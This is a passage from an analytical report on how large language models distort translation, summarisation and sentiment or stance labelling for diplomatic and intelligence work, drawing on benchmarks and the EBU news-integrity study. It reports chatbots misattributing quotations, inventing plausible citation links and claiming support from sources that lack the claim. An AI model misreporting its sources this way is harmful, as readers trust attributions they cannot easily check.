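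Asking which language the user wanted would have been sensible. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this most often, but many responses chose a language without asking. All eight models translated requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani into Russian, requests in Hebrew into Arabic, and requests in Thai into Lao. Claude produced 11 distinct pairs of request language and chosen language, GPT-5 produced 25, and the four Chinese models produced between 35 and 42 each. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced 39, so the division wasn't simply between Chinese and American companies.

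The models' choice of language depended on the word used. With "aggressor", France's Mistral Large translated requests in Spanish and Portuguese into Russian, but with "coloniser" it almost never chose a language. The models behaved most alike with "neighbour". Russian was the most common choice other than English for almost every model and word, partly because the 16 countries include four former Soviet republics besides Russia. No model defaulted to the language of its developer's home country.

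Gorovaia and colleagues say the Chinese models settle these conflicts without explanation, but their results clearly support this only for Qwen 3.7 Plus, which gave the fewest explanations. Kimi K3, DeepSeek v4 Flash and GLM-5 were among the models that explained their choices most, usually by mentioning a war or occupation.

The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so the ten repeats should be nearly identical, and the experiment has closer to 1,568 independent cases than 15,680. Another LLM, GPT-4o, classified the responses. The researchers did not test whether the patterns they report are statistically significant.

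An agency would rarely face this choice, because its software always specifies the target language. But a model may still assume who "the enemy" is without asking. Source texts often contain phrases such as "the occupier" and "our northern neighbor", and a model might replace one with a country's name, much as one system added North Korea to a sentence about a missile program. The experiment didn't test whether models do this.

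Place names are a more practical concern. Gorovaia and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found that LLMs tend to favor the territorial claims of the country whose language the question is written in. An American analyst prompting in English might therefore get the names English speakers prefer, even where the source text deliberately uses others.

### How far instructions help

Unlike older MT, LLMs let users request a particular tone. Tenzer and colleagues tested this with five emails from American employees to a supervisor. GPT-4.5 translated the emails into Japanese using three prompts. The first was only an instruction to translate. The second identified the reader as a Japanese supervisor and specified a suitably polite tone. The third added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as using the supervisor's surname and title.

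Fifty native speakers rated the appropriateness of the translations from 1 to 7, giving averages of 5.52 for the first prompt, 5.72 for the second and 5.83 for the third. The second prompt was a clear improvement on the first, but the further gain from the third could be due to chance. Without guidance, the model kept the American habit of using first names, which the other prompts largely corrected. Directness hardly changed with any of the prompts.

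The raters saw only the Japanese text, so they could judge whether it sounded right but not whether it matched the original. In one email, an employee asks for more time because a colleague's data are not up to date. The translation produced with the most detailed prompt added the phrase "my failure to check properly". This is normal Japanese modesty and softens the request, but in a diplomatic note it would be an admission of fault that the sender never made.

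Prompts that adapt a text to its reader therefore suit outgoing messages better than incoming ones, and even outgoing messages need a check by someone who knows both languages. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) examined whether a translation would still get the same label as its source text. It found that drawing on an LLM's cultural knowledge, which statistical MT systems lacked, could make the label more likely to change.

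For incoming text, the useful instruction is to keep the original tone, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Havaldar and colleagues compared a plain GPT-4 prompt with one that explained how literal translation can distort style and told the model to preserve it. They also gave the model five examples of native writing in the target language, which software had picked for their similarity to the source text in content and style. The table shows the resulting style alignment.

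| Test | Plain prompt | "Preserve style" prompt | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, into English | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Intimacy, into English | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Formality, into English | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Politeness, into Japanese | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Asking the model to preserve style helped only with formality in translation into English, but was much more useful in translation into Japanese. Giving the model examples improved the scores in every comparison, although the scoring models had trained on the same collections the examples came from, which may have inflated the scores. Bilingual annotators preferred the translations made with examples to those from the "preserve style" prompt, but only 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality, where 50% would mean no preference.

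Asking a model to be impartial appears to help even less. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) tested how models judge historical events on which American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts conflict. The models favored particular national accounts, and simple prompts to reduce the bias had little effect. Because the study tested opinions, it is only indirect evidence about translation.

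Agencies have better material for examples than most users because foreign ministries often publish their own English versions of official statements. Agencies could use these to build a glossary that fixes the translation of each graded verb, such as "regrets" or "condemns". They could also test a model by translating several hundred of the statements and counting how often "regrets" became "condemns" or the reverse, and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

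The GDELT Project suggests producing two versions of each document, one that is easy to read and one with notes on confidence, alternative translations, connotations and places where the system smoothed the text. An analyst who doesn't know the language could then see that "regrets" might also be "deplores" and ask a linguist about that one word. But the notes would come from the same kind of model as the translation, so they could be wrong in the same places.

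## Summaries that change who said what, or how surely

A softened translation still has about one sentence for each sentence in the source, so a linguist can compare the two line by line, while a summary may have one sentence for every fifty. Readers expect a summary to leave out most of the original, so they have no reason to suspect that something important has been cut. Phrases such as "according to a newspaper" and "possibly" are easy to cut because the sentence reads just as well without them.

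A summary that omits the speaker may lead to a false attribution, in which a statement is assigned to a person or body that did not make it. Words that weaken a claim, such as "possibly" or "reportedly", are called hedges in linguistics. A summary that drops them makes the claim appear more certain than it was in the source.

### Where the errors enter

Chatbots that answer from a store of files, such as NATO's AIDA, start with retrieval. Software cuts the files into passages, ranks them by how well they match the user's question and pastes the best matches into the prompt. The model doesn't receive the rest. If a passage begins "He added that the border would stay closed" and the name is in the previous passage, which wasn't retrieved, the model has to guess who "he" is from the rest of the prompt.

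Retrieval can also bring in the wrong document. Many of the public examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which the BBC and other members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how four chatbots answered questions about the news. ChatGPT and Copilot both drew on a website that the Czech army's secret service had designated as spreading Russian disinformation. A toolkit the EBU published alongside the study describes an answer Copilot gave Canada's CBC, which stated that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The answer accurately reflected its source, but that article was from 2023.

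Once the model has the documents, it selects what to keep, merges material from different documents and rewords it, and it can make errors at each step.

ChatGPT made a selection error when it wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. According to the cited source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data for a detailed study, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Both numbers in the answer were correct, but leaving out the 29 made the share 11% instead of 86%.

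Summaries that merge sources can blur who holds which view. When Sweden's SVT asked why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity combined claims from opposing sides of the war without making clear which side had made each one. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that chatbots often combine articles published at different times, which can produce a sequence of events that no single article describes.

Rewording can introduce errors even when a summary covers only one short document. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes extractive summaries, which pick out the most important sentences, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase them. Abstractive summaries are more prone to hallucination because a paraphrase can add claims that aren't in the source. An LLM asked simply to summarize a text will normally paraphrase it. Extractive summaries can still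 mislead, for example by keeping "He denied it" and dropping the question he was answering.

### One sentence, three changes

An LLM might shorten a press review's sentence "The spokesman, citing a newspaper, said the rebels denied agreeing to a truce" to "The ministry said the rebels rejected a truce." The summary is clear and grammatical, but it wrongly attributes the statement to the ministry instead of the spokesman, omits the newspaper he cited, and turns a denial that the rebels had agreed to a truce into a rejection of one.

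| Source text | Summary | Error | What the reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| citing a newspaper | (nothing) | Lost origin | The ministry has its own information about the rebels. |
| The spokesman | The ministry | New speaker | This is the ministry's official position. |
| denied agreeing to | rejected | Altered claim | The rebels have turned down an offer. |

Attributing the statement to the ministry may be a reasonable guess or an error, because the original sentence doesn't identify whom the spokesman represents. If the spokesman represents the president's office or an allied militia, the ministry has said nothing. The altered claim probably matters most to a diplomat. Rebels who deny having agreed may still be negotiating, or may have agreed in private, whereas "rejected" suggests that mediation has failed.

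The lost origin is the hardest to notice, and it changes how much the reader should believe. The original is a chain of reports:

spokesman → newspaper → rebels → "we have not agreed"

Suppose a ministry spokesman repeats newspaper reports correctly 95% of the time, and the newspaper he cites is right about the rebels 70% of the time. The chance that he repeats the report correctly and the report is true is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. A reader whose summary names only the ministry would put the chance that the claim is true near 95%.

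Leaving out the newspaper can also make analysts count one source as two. If a neighboring government repeats the same story, an analyst who reads only the summaries sees two governments confirming each other, though the full sentences would show that both got it from the same newspaper.

The EBU's examples include similar errors of all three kinds. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called a minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to President Zelensky, even though the article it cited named the right speaker. Copilot stated as fact a Czech politician's opinion, given in an interview, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history.

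In an answer about Turkey, Perplexity changed a claim inside quotation marks. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity wrote that they "remain unmet". This replaced a statement of principle with a judgment that Turkey had not met the criteria, and the answer did not name the Parliament as the speaker.

Perplexity also treated a lack of coverage as a denial. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The same mistake with a foreign ministry's website would produce "the ministry denies the report" when the ministry had not commented.

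Software doesn't find such errors reliably. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, tested this on summaries of conversations, perhaps the closest public material to meeting records. They translated correct English summaries into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, had native speakers check the translations, and used an LLM to plant one error in each. The error was a wrong name, a changed relation (which includes who said what) or an invented statement. Other LLMs then had to identify the type of error. The LLMs did worse on conversation summaries than on answers to factual questions, and did best in English and worst in Hindi. The conversations were everyday ones, without the careful wording of a negotiation.

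An agency would face a harder task, because in this test the models had the correct summary for comparison. The test's definition of a consistent summary is also narrower than an agency needs:

claims in the summary ⊆ claims in the correct summary

The symbol means that everything on the left must also be on the right. The summary "The spokesman said the rebels denied agreeing to a truce" meets this condition because it adds nothing, but it omits the newspaper as a source. Any test that looks only for unsupported additions will miss missing sources like this one.

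### How "possible" becomes "likely"

US intelligence analysts have an official vocabulary for uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their reports, ties each term to a range of probability.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
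| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Possible" is not on the scale, because an event with a 2% chance and one with a 90% chance are both possible. In their 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, US agencies said they used "may" and "might" when they could not judge the likelihood, and "cannot rule out" for unlikely events that were serious enough to mention.

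An estimate can climb this scale in small steps. Here an official warns an embassy about an attack:

| Stage | Wording | Probability the reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Official's words | We can't rule out an attack before the election. | Low |
| Translation | An attack before the election is possible. | None in particular |
| Summary | There may be an attack before the election. | None in particular |
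| Digest of ten summaries | An attack before the election is likely. | 55–80% |

The first two changes are defensible, but the last is an error. It could happen if ten documents mention a possible attack and the digest treats the repetition as evidence, even though all ten go back to the same official. An embassy that would send families home once an attack became more likely than not would then do so based on an estimate nobody had made.

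A summary that keeps "likely" can still mislead if it omits who said it. In an American intelligence report, an unattributed "likely" means that analysts put the chance at 55% to 80%, whereas a foreign colonel who says "probably" has no particular number in mind. British intelligence has its own scale, on which "realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to 50%, so shortening that phrase to "possible" loses that range. A summary is safer if it quotes the speaker's hedge and states the analyst's estimate separately.

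Summaries can also lose the numbers that show how uncertain a forecast is. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the US Geological Survey's model estimated a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini told Spain's RTVE that the agency had initially estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000". Perplexity gave Italy's Rai the whole range but added that the figures had no official confirmation, which makes a forecast sound like an unconfirmed death count.

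Speech may lose more hedges than writing when summarized. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges in Japanese YouTube videos about health before and after software shortened the transcripts. Conversational hedges, the equivalents of "I guess" or "sort of", tended to become rarer. Formal hedges became somewhat more common, but this increase was smaller than the drop in conversational ones. The size of the effect depended on how the transcript was shortened. Phone intercepts consist mostly of conversation, so the same tendency would turn "I guess they've moved it" into "They have moved it".

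The largest body of evidence on firmer claims comes from science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

- It drops the quantity. "Three of the five deserters said their pay had stopped" becomes "Deserters say their pay has stopped."
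- It moves the finding from the past to the present. "Patrols avoided the road in March" becomes "Patrols avoid the road."
- It turns a finding into advice. "The northern route had fewer checkpoints" becomes "Travelers should take the northern route."

These examples apply the study's categories to intelligence reporting. In the study, the most common change was dropping the quantity. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a conclusion in at least one of the broader forms, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, that number rose to 80. Across the models, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and a prompt to work step by step made no significant difference.

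Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the LLM summaries, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the developer mattered more than the model's age. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, while Llama 3.3 70B produced 69 to 73 more broad conclusions per 100 texts than the originals contained.

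These results are a warning that models tend to broaden findings, but they probably exaggerate the harm. Many people summarize past findings in the present tense without meaning to widen them, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. All the models have since had successors. An agency that runs its own system can lower the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Setting it to zero rather than 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Users of an ordinary chat window usually can't change this setting.

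### How often summaries are wrong

The EBU study is the largest test on current affairs. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

| Problem rated "significant" | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem | 45% |
| Sourcing: missing, wrong or unsupported | 31% |
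| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

The chatbots did badly on the questions closest to an analyst's work. Excluding sourcing problems, 46% of the answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU suggests that the chatbots struggled with the complicated timeline and the number of parties involved, which are features of most conflicts.

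There are reasons to discount the headline figure. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three chatbots, so Gemini accounts for much of the total. The broadcasters told the chatbots to use their material where possible, which may have prompted Gemini to claim sources it hadn't used. They were also judging how AI companies treat their own journalism while calling for tighter regulation of those companies. Results ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, perhaps partly because some raters were stricter. The BBC's results had improved from 51% to 37% in six months, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

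An agency's tool usually summarizes documents the agency already has, without searching the web. A leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, comes closer to that task. Vectara gives each LLM more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, on subjects including politics, law and finance. The prompt tells the model to use only the article and to keep the summary to a fifth of the article's length or less. Vectara's detection software then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

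In the first results on these articles, from late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long and complicated articles. Vectara does not explain why the stronger models did worse. They may add more inferences, which is useful in a conversation but breaks the rules of this task.

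Another leaderboard, FaithJudge, uses an LLM judge whose prompt includes examples of errors that people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1, which the State Department put behind StateChat in early 2026, had a rate of 11.9%. The two leaderboards use different texts and judges, so their rates can't be compared directly.

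Even the low rates add up in a daily digest. If a model invents something in 3.3% of its summaries, and the errors are independent, a digest of 30 summaries has a 37% chance of containing no inventions. At 13.6%, the chance is about 1%. The true chances may be better, because some of what the software flags will be false alarms or trivial, or worse, because neither rate is designed to count summaries that drop the source of a claim. Vectara also sells the detector it uses for scoring, which gives buyers a reason for caution.

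The findings above concern mainly English text. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, by Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), covers 30 languages and includes cross-lingual summarization, in which the summary is in a different language from the text. Results varied substantially between languages and task types, and models had persistent trouble writing across languages. Comparison with human ratings also revealed weaknesses in the automatic ratings. A model's ranking on an English leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to how well it will summarize Amharic or Pashto.

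Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five open models on short answers drawn from a Wikipedia article in the same language. Software flagged unsupported words in 3% of the largest model's answers in English, 6% in German, 8% in Danish and 19% in Icelandic. For the smallest model, the Icelandic figure was 60%. Thoresen and Smart warn that the software may raise more false alarms in languages with less data, so the true gap between languages is probably smaller.

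### Summarizing directly or translating first

An agency with a hundred pages of Turkish can have an LLM summarize them directly into English, or it can translate everything first and summarize the translation. Public evidence on which method is more accurate is indirect.

Direct summarization gives the model the author's own words, including signals that English lacks. In Turkish, *geldi* means that someone came, while *gelmiş* usually means that the speaker heard or inferred it. A translator may write "he came" for both, which removes the hedge before the text is summarized. A model that reads the Turkish could keep the hedge. The test of spoken Telugu questions also supports working from the original, since the LLM gave better answers from the Telugu text than from a machine translation of it.

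Translating before summarizing has an advantage in languages that LLMs know poorly, because the agency can use a specialized translation system. On a standard test set, the small NLLB-200 translated such languages into English better than a far larger LLM. The Icelandic results also give this approach some support, but less than they appear to, because those models had to write Icelandic as well as read it, while summarizing directly into English requires only reading it.

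The stronger argument for translating first is that an analyst who doesn't know the language can check the summary against an English text. Suppose, using invented figures, that translation keeps the right speaker for 97% of statements, summarizing the English keeps 96% of those, and summarizing the original directly keeps 94%. Before any checking, the direct route is slightly ahead, at 94% against 93%. If analysts then compare the summary with the translation and catch half of the summarizer's mistakes, the two-step route rises to 95%, while the direct route stays at 94% because they have no English text to check it against. A small difference in accuracy may therefore matter less than whether anyone can check the summary.

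Analysts can also combine the two routes. An LLM summarizes the source text directly and links each sentence to the passage it came from, and a different system translates only those passages. If the summary has "the ministry" where the translated passage has "a spokesman for the governor", the analyst knows which sentence to send to a linguist. This takes far less work than translating a hundred pages. It doesn't reveal what the summary left out, and it works only if the links are right.

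### Citations as a remedy

Links to sources are the usual answer to false attribution, and the case for them is good. The wrong speaker in the Ukrainian minerals story was one click from discovery, because the cited article had the right one. But a citation can fail in several ways, some much easier to notice than others. The EBU's testers found all of these:

- There is no link. Gemini gave no link to any specific article in 42% of its answers, although it often named a broadcaster as its source.
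- The link leads nowhere. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible addresses for pages that did not exist.
- The page is irrelevant. Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles by Belgium's VRT and used three. One of the others was about a mumps outbreak in 2012.
- The page is relevant but doesn't contain the claim. ChatGPT gave Switzerland's SRF detailed figures on Chinese exports, many of which were in neither of its sources.
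- The page contains the claim, but someone else made it. Copilot credited Germany's ZDF with an analysis of wildfire risk that came from a researcher at Imperial College London.
- The page is itself repeating someone. Gemini took a claim about Musk from Wikipedia, which credited "some media outlets" and pointed to a newspaper article behind a paywall.

Yle's reviewers called references that don't support the text "ceremonial citations". These may be worse than no references, because a long list of links makes an answer look well researched. Answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one link, and the Georgian broadcaster found that the chatbots mostly relied on English-language summaries when told to use its reporting.

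Software can catch the cruder errors by checking whether a cited file exists and contains the quoted words. An exact search would have caught Perplexity's version of the European Parliament's statement, but not the attribution of Svyrydenko's words to Zelensky, since the words were genuine. Exact search also fails on translated quotations because they do not match the source text. A tool for foreign-language material would therefore need to store the original words beside each translated quotation.

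Checking whether a passage supports a claim is harder to automate. A second LLM can compare the two, but *Halluverse-M3* suggests that it will do worst on conversations and on text in languages other than English. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, asks how to verify that LLM summaries meet Directive 203, which also requires analysts to make their sources traceable. It calls summarizing everything the agencies know about a subject "too powerful a tool to ignore", but warns that a model may entirely fabricate its sources.

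A citation is most useful when it is narrow, because readers can check two sentences in seconds but few will search a forty-page file. Before summarizing reported speech, the tool could also record the speaker, the speaker's own source, the verb and the hedge. For the truce sentence, the record would be "spokesman (employer not stated); a newspaper; denied agreeing; no hedge". Software could then flag any summary that changes the speaker or verb, or omits the newspaper. An LLM would write the record and could make mistakes there too, but a wrong entry in a four-item list is easier to spot than a missing phrase in a smooth paragraph.

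## Judging sentiment and stance

Some monitoring systems go further than summarizing and reduce each text to a label such as "negative" or "hostile", then count the labels. A decision-maker may see only a chart of the counts. Unlike a summary, the chart has no sentences that someone could compare with the source text to find a mistranslated insult.

### What the labels mean

Sentiment is the general mood of a text, usually labelled positive, negative or neutral. Stance is the attitude the text expresses toward a named target, usually labelled for, against or neither. Hostility means abuse, threats or hatred aimed at a person or group, usually labelled yes or no. These invented posts show how the three can differ.

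| Post | Sentiment | Stance on the minister | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a wonderful morning, the minister has resigned! | positive | against | no |
| It breaks my heart to see the minister treated like this. | negative | for | no |
| Someone should burn the minister's house down. | negative | against | yes |
| The minister will speak at noon. | neutral | neither | no |

An agency that used sentiment to measure support for the minister would get the first two posts backwards.

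When an LLM labels text, the prompt defines the labels. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) prompts GPT-4.1 to label a text negative if it presents a situation as bad or harmful, and neutral if it is purely factual. "Shelling killed 12 people at the market" arguably fits both. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) prompts a model to label Urdu comments typed in Latin letters by their dominant tone, using only 0 or 1 and giving no explanation. These forced labels are easy to count but don't show which comments were borderline.

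### Accuracy and F1

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hostile. A labeller catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, so it flags 80 + 90 = 170 posts. Its accuracy, the share of posts it labels correctly, is 89%, while a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

Researchers therefore also report precision, recall and a combination of the two called F1:

precision = hostile posts flagged ÷ all posts flagged = 80 ÷ 170 = 0.47

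recall = hostile posts flagged ÷ all hostile posts = 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.59

Many papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all labels. Here, the F1 of 0.94 for non-hostile posts raises macro F1 to 0.76, even though more than half of the flagged posts are harmless.

### Labelling the original or a translation

An agency can label the source text directly or translate it into English and label the translation. GDELT takes the second approach. The system it announced with version 2.0 of its database translates news in 65 languages as it arrives, then extracts events and tone from the English.

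Translating text into English before labelling its sentiment or stance makes it possible to use one tool for every language and to train it in the language with the most labelled examples. Analysts can also read the text behind each label. However, the labels are based only on what the translation preserves, and translation tends to make strong wording more neutral.

*Translate, then Detect* compared two methods of detecting toxic posts in 17 languages, classifying the original text directly or translating it first and using an English classifier. Translation beat the available off-the-shelf classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. This comparison somewhat favored translation because it used the best of many pairings of translator and classifier, but translation still won in 12 of 16 when the researchers kept the classifier constant. Classifiers trained on the same kind of posts in the original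 language beat translation in four of seven languages.

The researchers also had a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, do the labelling. It did better on English translations than on the originals in six of the seven low-resource languages. *No One Fits All* (2026) found a similar pattern with exam questions. Translating first helped most in low-resource languages. The advantage shrank as translation quality rose, and translation quality was mostly higher in languages the models already knew well.

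Translating text into English does not always help models judge sentiment. *Exploring Subjective Tasks in Farsi* (Rooein, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2025) tested three small open LLMs on 30,000 Persian product reviews, in the original and in NLLB's English translation. Translation lowered average F1 from 0.55 to 0.47 for Llama 3 and from 0.63 to 0.51 for Mixtral, but raised it from 0.42 to 0.47 for Qwen2. The prompt mattered more than the translation. For example, Mixtral scored 0.50 on the Persian text with one prompt and 0.77 with another that named the online shop the reviews came from.

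In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), GPT-5 labelled attitudes in Luxembourgish news comments best when it worked from English translations, but people had first corrected those translations by hand. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that software classified translated posts from cybercrime forums about as well as the originals. That task is closer to intelligence work than labelling news comments, but it depends less on tone. Ticona and Anastasopoulos studied whether translated crisis messages keep their urgency and found a substantial loss of quality, particularly in low-resource languages.

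### Why worse text can get better labels

The most relevant study for conflict monitoring had a seemingly contradictory result. *The Devil is in the Details* (Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) applied ConfliBERT, a family of small models trained on text about political violence to classify text rather than write it, to 11,326 sentences from UN Security Council documents. These documents have matching English, Arabic and Spanish versions by professional translators. Human coders had marked whether each sentence concerned political conflict or cooperation and, if so, whether that conflict or cooperation was verbal (such as a threat or an agreement) or material (such as an assault or aid).

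Four tools machine-translated the same sentences. The researchers then trained and tested ConfliBERT separately on each version, so a model tested on machine-translated text had also been trained on it. The table shows F1 scores.

| Language | Relevant or not: UN text | Relevant or not: best MT | Event type: UN text | Event type: best MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.672 | 0.680 |
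| Spanish | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.684 | 0.690 |
| English | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.680 | 0.690 |

Machine-translated text did slightly better in every case except relevance in English. The gaps are small, and some probably arose because the best of several machine versions was compared with a single UN version.

Yet the machine translations all had smaller vocabularies than the UN versions, and those in English and Arabic also had fewer rare words, including words that are rare in UN documents. Osorio and colleagues found that the rarity of the vocabulary was the strongest predictor of the model's confidence in the right answer.

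Both findings can be true because labeling a sentence takes much less information than reporting on it. Suppose three Arabic sentences say that a militia shelled, mortared and strafed a village, and the translator writes "attacked" each time. The classifier sees one common word instead of three rare ones, so it learns more easily to label such sentences as material conflict. But the analyst can no longer tell that the militia had aircraft. A high F1 on translated text is therefore good evidence that the labels are accurate, but not that the translation is fit to report from.

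These results may also overstate performance on other material. The UN's formal prose is easy to translate, and OPUS, one of the four tools, had trained on this collection. Osorio and colleagues warn that a model trained on one tool's output may do worse on original text or on another tool's output.

In *Keep it Local*, Osorio, Alsarra and colleagues compared running an English model on translations with running a Spanish or Arabic model on the originals, which is closer to the choice an agency faces. The English model scored about 0.01 higher on judging relevance in both languages. On event type, it scored higher for Arabic (0.668 against 0.629) but lower for Spanish (0.631 against 0.641). Translation cut the word count by 14% for Spanish and raised it by 10% for Arabic, so it doesn't distort all languages in the same way.

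The scores are less reassuring for event counts because both studies used equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant sentences. Suppose a model makes 8% errors in each direction, and only 500 of 10,000 news sentences are relevant. It flags 460 of those and 760 of the others, so only about 38% of the flagged sentences are relevant. If the number of relevant sentences doubled to 1,000, the number flagged would rise by only about a third, from 1,220 to 1,640.

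*Keep it Local* also criticizes ICEWS and POLECAT, two widely used databases of political events taken from news reports, for relying on low-quality translation or not disclosing their translation tools. A researcher who sees a jump in such data can't easily check whether the translation tool changed at the same time.

### Tests in Persian, Arabic, Urdu and African languages

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (Tohidi, Dashtipour and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 900 Persian Instagram texts, 300 each of positive, negative and neutral. Each model classified about 80% of the texts correctly, with no significant differences among them.

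The models recognized 84–88% of the positive texts but only 74–78% of the negative ones. GPT-4o labelled 58 of the 300 negative texts neutral, and Gemini labelled 37 of them positive. An agency that used these models to measure discontent would underestimate it. In a separate test of emotions, Claude recognized 89% of the fearful texts but only 70% of the hateful ones, most often mistaking hate for anger.

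Scores vary much more across African languages. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) tested a Google model that turns text into numbers, which a classifier then sorts. With three sentiment labels, it scored 75 out of 100 for Hausa, 60 for Amharic, 46 for Swahili and 34 for Oromo. Guessing would score about 33 if the labels were equally common. Swahili scored low even though plenty of translated Swahili exists, so good translation in a language does not guarantee good sentiment labels. *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025) tested older LLMs on posts in English, Sepedi and Setswana, and found big differences between topics, models and languages.

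Public tests of stance toward a named target are scarcer in these languages. The nearest large one is *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026), a competition in 22 languages. Systems had to classify posts as polarized or not, where polarized meant showing hostility or division between groups, and then classify the division as political, ethnic, religious or of another type. The table gives the best macro F1 in eight languages and how far native speakers agreed on whether posts were polarized. Agreement is measured by kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

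| Language | Agreement (kappa) | Polarized or not | Type of division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 0.78 | 0.835 | 0.644 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.932 | 0.844 |
| Swahili | 0.56 | 0.811 | 0.569 |
| Hausa | 0.48 | 0.834 | 0.480 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.825 | 0.532 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Urdu | 0.29 or 0.70 | 0.820 | 0.798 |
| Arabic | 0.25 | 0.849 | 0.670 |

The best systems therefore did about as well in Arabic, Persian, Urdu and Hausa as in English at deciding whether a post was polarized. But teams had thousands of labelled posts in each language to train on, which an agency may lack for a new conflict or dialect. Identifying the type of polarization was harder almost everywhere, and in Hausa the best score was below 0.5. Italian and German were among the hardest languages for deciding whether a post was polarized, at 0.730 and 0.761, despite plenty of data. Naseem and colleagues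 suspect that the models lacked knowledge of local politics.

### Sarcasm, religious formulas and coded insults

Sarcasm is hard to test well. *Irony Detection in Urdu Text* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.946 for a version of Llama 3 trained for the task, but its test set was translated from English. The score shows that the model can recognize English irony in Urdu words. An Urdu speaker who mocks a general by praising the general's love of democracy relies on knowledge that such a test doesn't cover.

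Idioms can also reverse a sentiment label. Rooein and colleagues give the example of the Persian *jāye to khālie*, literally "your place is empty", an affectionate way of saying the speaker wishes you were there. A literal English translation sounds lonely, so sentiment software might mark it negative. Another of their examples, "you're not very smart", is mild teasing among close friends but an insult in public.

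Religious formulas cause similar trouble. The Arabic *inshallah*, "God willing", can express a sincere hope, a routine courtesy or a polite refusal. *Hasbuna Allah wa ni'ma al-wakil*, "God is sufficient for us, and the best guardian", sounds serene in English, but people often say it when they feel wronged. Benchmarks rarely report results for such formulas separately, so it is unclear how often they cause errors.

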